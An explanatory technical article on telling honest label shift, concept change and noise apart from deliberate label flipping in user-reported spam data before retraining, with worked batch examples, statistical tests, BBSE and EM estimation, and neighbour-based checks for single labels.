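# Detecting label shift and label flipping in crowdsourced and user-labelled data before retraining

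## How user labels reach a model, and why they change

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or good mail. Many operators keep their classifiers current by retraining them on labels from users' spam reports, content flags and ratings, or from paid crowd workers. Such labels are cheap and arrive quickly, but they give every account holder a small influence over the next version of the model. When new labels look unusual, the operator has to find out why before training on them. The mail or comments themselves may have changed, people may have made mistakes, or someone may have mislabelled examples to steer the model.

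### From a click to a retrained model

Email filtering is an example of the loop. A filter sorts incoming mail, and users correct its mistakes with a button. The operator collects the newly labelled messages into a batch for the next retraining. The retrained filter replaces the old one, and its decisions determine what users see and correct the following week. Google (2007) told Gmail users that its filter worked only because they reported spam, and that their reports could override the system-wide filter in their own mailboxes. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, reported that clicks on Gmail's buttons fed a reputation score for each sender and supplied the examples from which the system inferred new filtering rules.

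A batch built this way is not a random sample of the mail because, as Taylor and colleagues pointed out, users label only the filter's errors. The operator therefore has to choose the correctly sorted examples itself. If fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, the unreported copies can enter the training data as good mail and outnumber the reported ones. Lockhart et al. (2020) addressed the same problem of interpreting silence in a classifier that learns from its end users' corrections. A user who doesn't respond may agree with the classifier or be too busy to look, and their algorithm estimates each user's response rate to tell the two apart. The method in a patent, *Feedback loop for spam prevention*, avoids this guesswork by polling chosen users on a selection of their incoming mail, including good messages.

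The loop is also open to outsiders by design. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) observes that dataset creators often invite outsiders in, whereas computer security traditionally keeps them away from a system. One of its examples is a spam filter that accepts reports, because an outsider can send corrupted samples to it directly.

Checking a waiting batch takes some computation and perhaps some hours of human review, and the operator can leave out any suspect label. Once a model trained on bad labels is in service, fixing the problem takes more work. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (2019), a guide for security reviews at Microsoft, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues ask whether a team could isolate the contaminated data, retrain the affected models or roll back to an earlier version. By then, some remedies no longer work. *AI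 Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, suggests adding clean examples to outnumber a few poisoned ones, but notes that this works only during training. It recommends sanitising the data before every training run.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) say in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that standard performance figures usually reveal an attack meant to degrade a whole model. They add that finding such an attack at testing or deployment may be less desirable than preventing it in training. An attack on one sender's newsletters might barely change those figures. Complaints might not expose it either, because many users hardly ever open their spam folder and so rarely correct good mail that lands there by mistake.

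A middle course is to train the new model and test it before release. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, draws on Google's experience with abuse and recommends running the old and new classifiers on the same traffic and requiring the new one to classify a hand-curated "golden dataset" correctly. This can keep a damaged model from being released, but it requires a training run and does not identify the labels that caused the damage. Ordinary user labels are a poor substitute for the curated set. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, calculated that if 6% of the labels used for measurement are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% might appear to have a rate between 5.5% and 6.5%, and one with a true rate of 1% might appear to have a rate between 5% and 7%, so the worse filter can appear better.

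Checking labels first delays retraining. Taylor and colleagues reported that the source and content of a dedicated spam campaign can change by the hour. An operator who holds back a week of honest reports leaves users exposed to the mail they were reporting.

### Two ways to split the same data

Write a labelled example as a pair (x, y), where x is the message, or the numerical description of it that the classifier reads, and y is its class. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out two equivalent ways to factorise it:

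p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y)

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

In the upper line, p(y) is the share of each class and p(x|y) describes the messages within each class. This is like drawing a message by first choosing spam or good mail, then choosing a message of that kind. In the lower line, p(x) describes the mail as a whole, and p(y|x) is the chance that a message with given content is spam. The two lines always agree on the data, but both are useful because a change in the world often alters one factor and leaves another fixed. Researchers define the kinds of change by which factor stays fixed.

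In these formulas, y is the correct label. An operator receives the submitted label, the one a user or crowd worker gave, which may be wrong. An odd-looking batch can therefore come from a change in p(x, y) or from submitted labels that differ from the correct ones.

### Two changes in the world

**Label shift** changes the class shares p(y) but leaves p(x|y) unchanged. For example, spammers might send more of their usual junk. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) defines label shift as a change in the share of at least one class while the distribution of features within every class stays the same. It is also called prior probability shift, target shift and global drift.

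Label shift has a side effect that is easy to mistake for a change of standards. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a given message is spam rise in proportion to the odds of spam overall. If spam goes from 20% to 30% of the mail, the multiplier is (0.3/0.7) ÷ (0.2/0.8), or about 1.7, and a message so ambiguous that it had an even chance of being spam now has a chance of about 63%. So p(y|x) moves for borderline messages even though nobody has changed their mind about what spam is. The change is at least predictable, and *Shift Happens* (2021) describes how to use the same theorem to correct an existing classifier's predictions once the new class shares are known. (The mirror image is covariate shift, in which p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not; *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish it from label shift.)

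**Concept change** means that the correct label for the same input changes. For example, subscribers tire of a newsletter they used to read and now want it filtered out. According to *Shift Happens*, this kind of shift is generally hard to adapt to because the relationship between input and label has changed in an unknown way.

Whether a case counts as concept change depends on which definition of the class the operator has adopted. Taylor and colleagues give Google's definition of spam as anything the user does not want, so a change in the user's taste changes the correct label. The TREC Spam Track, the laboratory evaluation that Cormack and Kołcz build on, counted mail as spam only if it was unsolicited and its sender had no current relationship with the recipient. Under that definition, a newsletter that somebody signed up for is still good mail after they tire of it, and reporting it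 as spam would be an error.

### Two ways for a label to be wrong

**Label noise** is honest error, such as when a hurried reader reports a genuine notice from their bank as spam. Cormack and Kołcz cite studies in which people explicitly asked to sort mail got 3% to 7% of it wrong. They suspect that "report spam" buttons produce more errors where the operator counts every unreported message as good. They also compared labels from volunteers on the web with careful reference labels for 80,476 messages, most of which came from the energy company Enron. The volunteers disagreed with the reference on 5,535 messages, about 7%. They called 10.5% of the good mail spam, but only 4.2% of the spam good.

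The lopsidedness matters for the label mix. Let a be the share of spam that arrives with the label "good", and b the share of good mail that arrives with the label "spam". Then

submitted spam share = p(spam)(1 − a) + p(good) b

At the volunteers' error rates, users would label about 27.6% of mail as spam when only 20% is spam, even without an attacker. The volunteers were judging strangers' mail, and people probably label their own more accurately, but comparing raw user labels with a true class share can still mislead. In *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, Sculley and Cormack (2008) found changes to spam filters that worked against simulated, uniformly random errors, but errors made by real users remained difficult to handle.

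People can disagree about a label without any of them being wrong. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (2007) uses "gray mail" for messages that could reasonably be either spam or good, and that users often disagree about. According to *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008), even an optimal filter will do badly on gray mail unless it accounts for individual preferences. Disagreement also causes problems in subjective crowd work, where *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found that methods for removing workers who submit junk labels often remove workers who honestly disagree instead.

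**Label flipping** is deliberate, as when a spammer's accounts mark the spammer's own mail as "not spam". The NIST report's glossary defines it as a data poisoning attack by an adversary "restricted to changing the training labels", so the inputs stay the same. Vassilev and colleagues use the term a little more loosely in the NIST report's main text, where the adversary may also generate new training examples and attach wrong labels to them. Both versions differ from clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker controls some of the examples but not their labels.

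Label flipping also happens in deployed systems. Bursztein counted at least four large malicious attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, when advanced spammer groups were reporting masses of spam as not spam. He also described a black-market post on how to use Google against a competitor. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) notes that research on noisy labels generally does not focus on malicious labellers. It simulates "trolls", who flip a given percentage of labels, separately from "lazy trolls", whose labels are merely noisy, although a single wrong label looks the same from either.

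### What a defender may hold

A batch is easier to judge when the operator can compare it with checked history, meaning earlier batches whose labels have passed review. Checked history gives the operator an expected label distribution, which is the share of each class that the application should see. It also provides the training data for a reference classifier, which never trains on the batch under test. Marshall and colleagues advise teams to learn the statistical norms of their training data and to measure variation daily.

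A trusted set, such as Bursztein's golden dataset, is a small collection of examples whose labels have been checked by people the operator trusts. It tends to stay small because careful labelling is expensive and, with email, intrusive. Cormack and Kołcz note that assessors can typically view messages only under restrictive conditions.

Account records show who submitted each label and how that person's earlier reports turned out. *Trusting spam reporters* (2008) proposed a filter that maintains a trust level for each user based on their reporting behaviour. Such records are less informative about new accounts, and Taylor and colleagues reported that spammers were creating thousands of accounts despite puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups. An operator who buys labels from a third party may have no account records.

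### Four batches

In this example, an operator retrains a mail filter every week on 10,000 messages, each labelled by a user. In a normal week, 2,000 of them (20%) are spam. For simplicity, the example assumes that users make no honest mistakes, although at the error rates above a real batch would contain several hundred. The operator receives four batches.

Batch A comes from a real spam wave. Users label it honestly, and 3,000 of the 10,000 messages are spam. The additional spam resembles the usual spam, so this is pure label shift. In practice, a spam wave rarely causes only label shift, because a new campaign brings new wording and new senders, which also change p(x|y).

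In batch B the mail is normal, with 2,000 spam messages. But a rival publisher uses accounts it controls to report 1,000 newsletters that their readers want. As a result, 30% of the messages are labelled spam, the same as in batch A.

Batch C also contains normal mail, but an attacker flips 500 labels from spam to good and another 500 from good to spam. In the formula above, a is 500/2,000 and b is 500/8,000, so the submitted spam share is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.0625 = 20%. This equals the true spam share, even though a tenth of the labels are wrong.

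Batch D contains the same 10,000 messages as batch B, including the same 1,000 newsletters. This time users are reporting the newsletters honestly, because they have come to regard them as spam, and the operator follows Google's rule that unwanted mail is spam.

| Batch | Cause | Labels reading "spam" | Messages that are spam | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Label shift | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
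| B | Label flipping | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| C | Label flipping | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| D | Concept change | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |

Batches B and D contain the same messages with the same submitted labels, so the operator cannot tell them apart from the (x, y) data alone and needs other information, such as which accounts submitted the reports. The right responses are still opposite, because training on batch B would make the filter start filtering out newsletters that people want to read, while discarding the 1,000 reports in batch D would leave it delivering mail that its users have asked it to stop.

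## The overall label mix: testing it and estimating what it should be

The cheapest test of a batch ignores the messages and counts the labels. In the mail example, the operator expects 20% of the labels to read "spam" and has to decide how far from 20% is too far. If each of n labels reads "spam" with probability p, independently of the others, the share varies by chance with a standard error of

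√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10,000) = 0.004

or 0.4 percentage points. Chance seldom moves a share by more than three standard errors, so the operator might set alarm limits at 18.8% and 21.2%. Batches A and B, both at 30%, lie 25 standard errors above the expected share and raise an alarm. Batch C lies exactly on the expected share and raises none, although a tenth of its labels are wrong.

### How large a departure is too large

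With more than two classes, such as ratings from one to five stars, the operator can test all the shares at once with a chi-square statistic:

χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

For batches A and B this comes to 1,000²/2,000 + 1,000²/8,000 = 625. With two classes, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in only 5% of batches.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the observed and expected shares. It is 0.10 for batches A and B. If the true class mix is as expected, this distance is the minimum share of labels that must be wrong. In batch B the attacker flipped exactly that share. In batch C the minimum is zero because flips in opposite directions cancel out. The minimum does not apply to batch A because the true mix has changed.

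For the same change in the label mix, chi-square grows with batch size but the distance doesn't. If 21% of the labels are "spam" instead of 20%, the distance is 0.01 at any batch size, while chi-square is about 0.6 for a batch of 1,000, 6.25 for 10,000 and 625 for a million. An operator with very large batches would get chi-square alarms almost every week over changes too small to matter, so it is better to set a limit on the distance.

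Even at 10,000 messages, limits that allow only for sampling error are too tight, because the true share of spam changes from week to week. Suppose that share has a standard deviation of 2 points across ordinary weeks. Combined with the sampling error of 0.4 points, this gives a total standard deviation of √(2² + 0.4²), or 2.04 points, so limits of 18.8% and 21.2% would raise an alarm in more than half of ordinary weeks. Limits set three total standard deviations either side of the average would be near 14% and 26%. Batches A and B still fall outside these limits, but an attacker could add 500 false spam reports in an average week without raising an alarm.

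Labels within a batch aren't independent either. If all the mail arrived in campaigns of 20 near-identical copies with the same label, 10,000 messages would be as informative about the spam share as 500 independent ones, and the standard error would be 1.8 points instead of 0.4. The simplest way to allow for both effects is to base the limits on how much the spam share varied across past batches that passed review.

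### Slow drift

An attacker who adds 100 false spam reports a week raises the submitted share to 21%, which is inside even the tight limits. A running sum can catch this because it accumulates small departures in the same direction. If x is this week's share in percent, the operator computes

new sum = max(0, old sum + x − 20 − k)

and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit h. The allowance k stops ordinary fluctuations from building up, and a second sum of the same form watches for falls. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, test. With k = 0.5 and h = 2 (five times the sampling error), the attacker's extra point adds 0.5 to the sum in an average week, and the sum passes the limit in about the fifth week.

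That speed depends on the true share being stable. If weekly shares have a standard deviation of 2.04 points, a limit of five standard deviations is about 10 points, and the same attack takes about 20 weeks to reach it. By then the attacker has added about 2,000 false labels to the training data.

The operator also has to choose where the expected 20% comes from. If it is an average of recent batches, a slow attack raises the average too, so the attacked batches no longer stand out. A fixed figure based on past data with checked labels avoids this, but it goes out of date when the real mix drifts, and then honestly labelled batches trigger the alarm.

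*Detecting shifts in your data*, an IQT Labs post by Mejia and Gornet, describes a running test on the classes that a model predicts. The algorithm tallies the predictions and computes a score that rises as the tally departs from the expected mix. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed shifts. Mejia and Gornet tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by removing some of the zeros and measuring how often the score passed the threshold within 1,000 images. They describe it as far from the state of the art. It is attractive to an operator with suspect labels because the score depends only on the inputs and the model, so nobody can change it by flipping labels.

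### Estimating the class mix from the messages alone

A count of predictions is still only a rough guide to the true mix, because a classifier makes mistakes. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows how to allow for those mistakes with a method called Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE). Its example is a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January the classifier flags 5% of patients, and the clinic wants to know the real rate before any diagnoses have been confirmed. BBSE is designed for new data without labels, so an operator with suspect labels can set them aside, estimate the mix, and compare the estimate with the mix in the labels.

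The operator first runs the reference classifier on checked messages and records how often it gives each answer for each true class. These rates form the classifier's confusion matrix, C. Suppose they are as follows.

| | Message is spam | Message is good |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier predicts spam | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Classifier predicts good | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Write p for checked history, q for the batch and ŷ for the predicted class. Under label shift, p(x|y) = q(x|y). The classifier is a fixed function of the message, and therefore its error rates within each class also stay the same: p(ŷ|y) = q(ŷ|y). The share of the batch that receives each prediction is then

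q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y), summed over the true classes y

In matrix form, the predicted shares equal C times the true shares. The operator already has C and can count the predicted shares, so multiplying them by the inverse of C gives the true shares. Lipton and colleagues solve for the ratios w(y) = q(y)/p(y), which contain the same information. In batch A, w is 1.5 for spam and 0.875 for good mail.

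With two classes the algebra is short. Let r be the share of messages that the classifier flags as spam, s the true spam share, t the true-positive rate (0.90) and f the false-positive rate (0.05). The flagged messages are the spam it catches plus the good mail it flags by mistake:

r = t s + f (1 − s), so s = (r − f) / (t − f)

In batch A, the classifier flags 0.90 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 30.5% of the messages, and the formula gives (0.305 − 0.05)/0.85 = 30%. In batch B it flags 22%, and the formula gives 20%.

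| Batch | Submitted spam share | Flagged by the classifier | Estimated spam share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30.5% | 30% | 0 |
| B | 30% | 22% | 20% | 10 points |
| C | 20% | 22% | 20% | 0 |

The estimate distinguishes batch A from batch B, which the label count could not do. Batch A's labels agree with its messages, but batch B has about 1,000 more spam labels than its messages can account for, as does batch D, where the reports are honest. The comparison uses two figures for the same batch, so weekly swings in the true spam share don't invalidate it. Batch C still passes because the gap measures only the net number of wrong labels (good mail labelled spam minus spam labelled good), and in batch C the two kinds of error cancel.

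The correction matters most when a class is rare. If only 1% of the mail were spam, this classifier would flag about 5.9% of all mail, mostly by mistake. According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, the correction addresses the classifier's bias, so it is useful even when the class mix hasn't changed. After submitting their paper, Lipton and colleagues learned of a 1966 forerunner of the correction in epidemiology, where the same reasoning applies to imperfect screening tests.

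### How precise the estimate is

Dividing by t − f magnifies the sampling error in the flagged share. With rates of 0.90 and 0.05, the standard error of the estimate for a batch like B is √(0.22 × 0.78/10,000)/0.85, or about 0.5 points. For a poor classifier with rates of 0.6 and 0.4, it is √(0.44 × 0.56/10,000)/0.2, or about 2.5 points. If the two rates are equal, the classifier flags the same share of messages whatever the true mix is, so the mix can't be estimated.

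These figures assume the two rates are known exactly. In practice the operator measures them on a trusted set, and the error in those measurements can exceed the sampling error in the batch. With 1,000 checked messages, of which 200 are spam, the standard error of the estimate rises from 0.5 to about 1 point for the good classifier and from 2.5 to about 8 points for the poor one. With the poor classifier, the 10-point gap in batch B would be hard to distinguish from error. A larger batch doesn't reduce the error that comes from the trusted set.

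The general bound that Lipton and colleagues proved has the same shape. For k classes, n checked examples and m messages in the batch, the squared error in the ratios w is, with high probability, at most a constant times

(1/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

Here ‖w‖ grows with the size of the shift, and σ, the smallest singular value of a version of the confusion matrix, falls to zero if the classifier can't tell some of the classes apart. The bound requires every class in the batch to occur in the checked history. If several classifiers are available, the authors suggest choosing the one with the largest σ. If the classifier can't distinguish two classes, the operator can merge them and still estimate the others.

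Honest mistakes by users also create a gap between the submitted and estimated shares. At the error rates of Cormack and Kołcz's web volunteers, the gap would be 7.6 percentage points when 20% of the mail is spam and 6.1 points when 30% is. The operator therefore has to compare a batch's gap with the usual gap in past batches rather than with zero.

### The likelihood method

BBSE turns each prediction into a yes or a no and counts them, which throws away the difference between a message that the classifier scores at 0.55 and one that it scores at 0.99. (A version that averages the scores recovers some of this.) An older method uses the scores directly. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published it in 2002, and Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, set out its steps. It looks for the class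 mix that makes the batch's messages most probable, by means of a procedure called expectation maximisation (EM):

1. Start by assuming that the batch has the historical class mix.
2. Adjust every message's score for the assumed mix, by multiplying its probability for each class by the assumed share over the historical share and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one.
3. Average the adjusted scores over the batch, and take the result as the new assumed mix.
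4. Repeat the adjustment and averaging until the mix stops changing.

The adjustment also yields a corrected score for each message, which is useful in tests on single examples.

The classifier above illustrates the procedure, even though it gives only two answers. In checked history, 82% of the messages it flags and 2.6% of those it passes are spam, so each message scores either 82% or 2.6%. In batch A it flags 3,050 messages and passes 6,950, and the average score is 26.7%. Adjusting the scores for a mix of 26.7% spam raises the average to 29.0%, and the next two rounds give 29.7% and 29.9%. The estimate settles at 30%, the same as BBSE's. In batch B the first average is already 20% and stays there.

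The two methods agree in this example because the classifier produces no finer scores. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) found the same thing experimentally in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*. When the likelihood method had only the information in a confusion matrix, it performed about as well as BBSE. With full scores, its squared error was two to ten times lower, depending on the size of the shift. They concluded that its advantage comes from the finer scores, not from how it fits the class mix.

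In exchange, the scores must be calibrated, which means that among checked messages with a score of 0.8, about 80% should be spam. Neural networks are often overconfident and need a correction fitted on held-out checked data. Garg and colleagues split the method's error into a sampling part, which shrinks as the batch grows, and a calibration part, which doesn't. BBSE can work with uncalibrated scores because the confusion matrix measures the classifier's errors.

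Alexandari and colleagues tested the effect of calibration by simulating a severe shift on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 8,000 checked images and 8,000 in the shifted set. Without calibration, the median squared error of EM was almost nine times that of BBSE with averaged scores. After a calibration that included a separate bias term for each class, EM's error was less than a quarter of BBSE's. Temperature scaling, the more common method, adjusts all classes by a single number and hardly helped EM in this test. They also proved that the likelihood has no local peaks lower than its maximum, so EM can't get stuck on one. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) has since added theoretical support for the likelihood method's robustness, which experiments had already found.

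BBSE is the safer choice for an operator with a small trusted set and a deep network that may be poorly calibrated. EM becomes attractive once the operator has enough checked messages to calibrate the scores for each class, and running both takes little extra work.

### From the 2018 experiments to current benchmarks

Lipton and colleagues tested BBSE on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with simulated shifts. To test detection, they removed some examples of one digit from the training and validation data, then compared the classifier's outputs on the validation and test sets. When there was no shift, the false-alarm rate stayed at the intended level. With half the digit's examples removed, the test detected the shift more often than a leading test that compared the images directly, and its performance improved as they trained the classifier for longer. To test estimation, they compared BBSE with kernel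 mean matching, which estimates the label mix by comparing images directly. They couldn't run kernel mean matching on more than about 8,000 examples, and its error fell more slowly than BBSE's as the data grew.

Those rivals are now mostly of historical interest, and later work compares descendants of BBSE and EM. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, introduced LEIP, which goes through the classifier's predictions from most to least confident. It adjusts each prediction's scores for the class mix counted so far, then adds the most likely class to the count. They compared LEIP with a raw count of predictions, with EM, and with RLLS, a version of BBSE that pulls the estimate towards "no change". The table gives mean squared errors in w, multiplied by 1,000, on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 checked images. "Calibrated" means temperature scaling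 plus a bias term for each class.

| Method | Severe shift | Moderate shift | Mild shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count of predictions | 50.1 | 9.23 | 1.30 |
| RLLS, calibrated | 4.66 | 1.47 | 1.38 |
| EM, uncalibrated | 14.06 | 3.37 | 1.45 |
| EM, calibrated | 3.16 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| LEIP, calibrated | 2.07 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

LEIP's lead depends on good calibration. Under severe shift with uncalibrated scores, RLLS beat both EM and LEIP. Correction can also increase error when the trusted set is small. With only 1,000 checked images and a mild shift, the raw count had the lowest error, at 1.41 against 2.12 for the best version of LEIP, because correcting for the classifier's errors added more error from noise than it removed from bias. The result would probably differ for a mail filter with rare spam, where a raw count is much more biased than it is across ten classes of similar size.

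In these benchmarks, the researchers shifted the class mix of correctly labelled images, with no attackers involved, and measured how well each method recovered the new mix. The results therefore support the estimate, but they don't show how reliably comparing it with submitted labels would reveal flipping in real mail.

### When batches keep arriving

An operator who retrains weekly can pool several batches to reduce sampling error, but Lipton and colleagues pointed out that a longer window also makes the estimate less current. In the mail example, pooling four weeks would halve the sampling error from about 0.5 to 0.25 points. If the spam share were rising by a point a week, however, the four-week average would lag 1.5 points behind the current share, and honest labels would seem to contain too much spam.

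Researchers studying online label shift try to choose the window automatically. Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, date the first such method to 2021. The performance guarantee in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) depends on how much the class mix varies over the whole period. Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, start from a BBSE estimate at each step, which is correct on average but very noisy because a step may bring only a few examples. Their algorithm averages over long stretches while the mix is steady and over short ones when it changes, without needing to know in advance how much it will change. In their experiments, this often improved classification accuracy by 1 to 3%.

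Hu and Barria adapted EM to a stream. Their method starts from a prior belief about the class mix and revises it after each new example, instead of going back over the whole batch. On two large image collections, they report that its estimates were up to 12% closer to the true mix than those of earlier methods, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions. The batch version's estimates were up to 40% closer. In their analysis, faster adaptation made the estimate less precise.

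The whole-batch methods are usually enough for weekly retraining, since the operator has the complete batch before training starts. The streaming methods suit systems that update daily or continuously.

### When the comparison misleads

BBSE and EM both assume that p(x|y) hasn't changed, and a new spam campaign easily breaks that assumption. Suppose the extra 1,000 spam messages in batch A use new wording, and the reference classifier catches only 40% of them. It flags 1,800 of the usual spam, 400 of the new spam and 350 good messages, or 25.5% of the batch, which gives an estimated spam share of 24.1%. Users honestly label 30% of the batch as spam, about 6 points more than the estimate. If the classifier caught only 5% of the new spam, it would flag 22% of the batch, exactly as in batch B. Honest reports of spam that the filter misses can therefore look like an attack, even though they are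 the reports an operator most needs.

Even textbook cases of label shift break the assumption that the examples within each class stay the same. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of COVID-19, where the share of positive cases changed at the same time as treatment, the age of patients and the virus itself. Its benchmark has 560 pairs of datasets, including one on toxic comments, in which the class mix and the examples within each class can both change. The paper adds that change within classes is hard to confirm as small from limited data.

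An operator can at least look for large violations of the label-shift assumption. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the checked messages by the estimated ratios w and comparing them with the batch. If label shift is the whole explanation, the two sets should differ by no more than sampling error. *Quantification under prior probability shift* (2018) proposes a related test, which checks whether any mixture of historical spam and good-mail scores could reproduce the scores in the batch. A failure is evidence against pure label shift, but a pass is weaker evidence for it, because a batch can pass when the assumption is false. For example, if the new spam in batch A had the same scores as ordinary good mail, the batch would match a mixture of 20% spam and 80% good mail and pass the test.

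How users choose what to label can cause the same problem. They mostly correct the filter's errors, so most of the spam they label is spam the filter missed. A true-positive rate measured on all mail is therefore far too high for the batch. The operator can either measure both rates on checked messages collected the same way as the batch, or estimate the class mix of the whole mail stream and compare it with labels from a random sample of that stream.

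The reference classifier must also not have been trained on the batch's labels. Suppose the operator retrains on batch B first and then uses the new model for the estimate. If the model has learned to flag 90% of the 1,000 newsletters, it flags 1,800 spam messages, 900 newsletters and 350 other good messages. That is 30.5% of the batch, which gives an estimate of 30%, so the false labels appear correct. Lipton and colleagues suggest that a web service might use the classifier already in service, which saves training a new one. This is risky for a filter that learns from user reports every week, because a slow attack may already have shaped the deployed model. A classifier trained only on checked data is safer, though the operator will need to update it as the mail changes.

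An attacker who can also send mail can evade the comparison. Suppose the attacker in batch B sends 1,000 ordinary spam messages to accounts they control and marks them all "not spam". The batch now has 11,000 messages, of which 3,000, or 27.3%, are labelled "spam". The reference classifier flags the same 2,200 messages as before and 900 of the new ones, and the estimated spam share is also 27.3%. The gap has disappeared, even though the batch now holds 2,000 false labels instead of 1,000. A plain count of the labels still raises an alarm, but the estimate seems to confirm a genuine spam wave.

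## Distance from the current label: tests on single examples

The tests so far apply to a whole batch. They can show that batch B has too many spam labels, but not which ones to remove, and they miss batch C. To find individual wrong labels, the operator has to compare each message with the class it was assigned.

"Distance from the current label" has no agreed definition. It can mean any score of how poorly an example fits its submitted label. Some scores compare the example with other examples, some use a classifier's predictions, and some measure how far apart two labels are on a rating scale or in a tree of categories. A high score makes a label suspect, and the operator chooses the cut-off for flagging.

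### Neighbours and class centres

Comparing messages requires a feature space, a numerical representation in which similar messages lie close together. The simplest score takes an example's k nearest neighbours in that space and measures how many disagree with its label:

d = (neighbours with a different label) / k

Suppose a message labelled "not spam" has 20 nearest neighbours, and 17 of them are labelled spam. Its score is 17/20, or 0.85. An operator who flags every score above 0.5 would flag this message.

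With 20 neighbours the score can take only 21 values, so many examples tie. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) applied the score to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images after an attack had flipped 3% of the labels, and 396 images tied at the top score of 1.0. If reviewers had time for only 100 of them, they could not use the score to choose which.

A class-centre score compares the example with the average of each class instead:

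score = similarity to the best other class centre − similarity to its own class centre

A positive score means that another class fits the example better. In Dey and Islam's version, every example that fits its own class best scores zero. About 92% of the images scored zero, and the rest had roughly 4,000 different scores, which makes the ranking much finer among the examples a reviewer would check. The drawback is that a single average represents each class. Good mail includes personal letters, bank notices and newsletters, and their average may not resemble any of them.

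Classes also differ in how widely their examples spread. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) allows for this by fitting a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to each class. It flags a label when the example's likelihood under the alternative class, divided by its likelihood under the submitted one, exceeds a threshold. Suppose a message labelled good lies 3 units from the centre of good mail and 2 units from the centre of spam, measured along a single feature. The class-centre score would flag it. But if good mail has a standard deviation of 2 units and spam only 0.5, the message is 1.5 standard deviations from the centre of good mail and 4 from the centre of spam. It is then about 240 times more likely under the distribution for good mail, so the likelihood test does not flag it.

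The choice of feature space may matter more than the choice of score, as Dey and Islam found when they ran the same neighbour test in several feature spaces.

### When the neighbours' labels are wrong too

The neighbours' labels also come from users. If an attacker flips 12 of the 17 neighbours labelled spam to "not spam", only 5 of the 20 still disagree with the message's label. The score falls from 0.85 to 0.25 and the message passes the test.

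Scattered flips rarely do this. If the attacker in batch C picked the labels to flip at random, a quarter of the spam in the batch would have the wrong label, but only about one in ten messages like this one would have its score fall to 0.5 or below. Concentrated flips are much more effective. In batch B the attacker reported 1,000 newsletters as spam. If those are all the newsletters in the batch, a newsletter's nearest neighbours are mostly other newsletters with the same false label, and its score is close to zero.

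Class centres have the same weakness, because false labels affect where the centres are. Suppose a newsletter has an average similarity of 0.8 to other newsletters, 0.4 to other good mail and 0.2 to spam, and its similarity to a centre is its average similarity to the members of that class. With correct labels, the 8,000 good messages include the 1,000 newsletters, so a newsletter's similarity is 0.45 to the good centre and 0.2 to the spam centre. A newsletter labelled spam therefore scores 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25 and looks suspicious. With batch B's labels, newsletters make up a third of the messages labelled spam, so the similarity to each centre is 0.4 and the score is zero.

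Dey and Islam tried to reduce this contamination by dropping the 20% of examples in each class furthest from its centre and recomputing the centre. In batch B, that would remove 600 of the 3,000 messages labelled spam. Even if all 600 were newsletters, 400 newsletters would remain.

Taking neighbours and centres from checked history is safer, because the attacker can't change those labels by reporting new mail. In batch B, all 20 of a newsletter's neighbours would be older newsletters labelled good, so it would score 1.0. But the honest reports in batch D would also score 1.0, because the history records what users used to want. History is also a poor guide to new kinds of mail. Every message has 20 nearest neighbours, even if none is similar, so the operator should check how far away they are. That check may miss a spam campaign that imitates bank notices, because its nearest neighbours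 may be genuine notices and very close.

### Relabelling by neighbours

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) proposed an early defence that relabels training examples using their neighbours. Each example takes the most common label among its k nearest neighbours if that label's share reaches a threshold η, and otherwise keeps its own. The main experiment used an η of 0.5. With two classes, the majority share is always at least 0.5, so in effect every example took its neighbours' most common label.

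The attacker had full knowledge of the training data, the features and the learning algorithm. To choose each flip, the attacker tried flipping every remaining label in turn, retrained the classifier each time, and kept the flip that raised the error most on a separate set of examples. Choosing 20 flips among 100 examples requires training the classifier 1,810 times, so the attack suits only small datasets.

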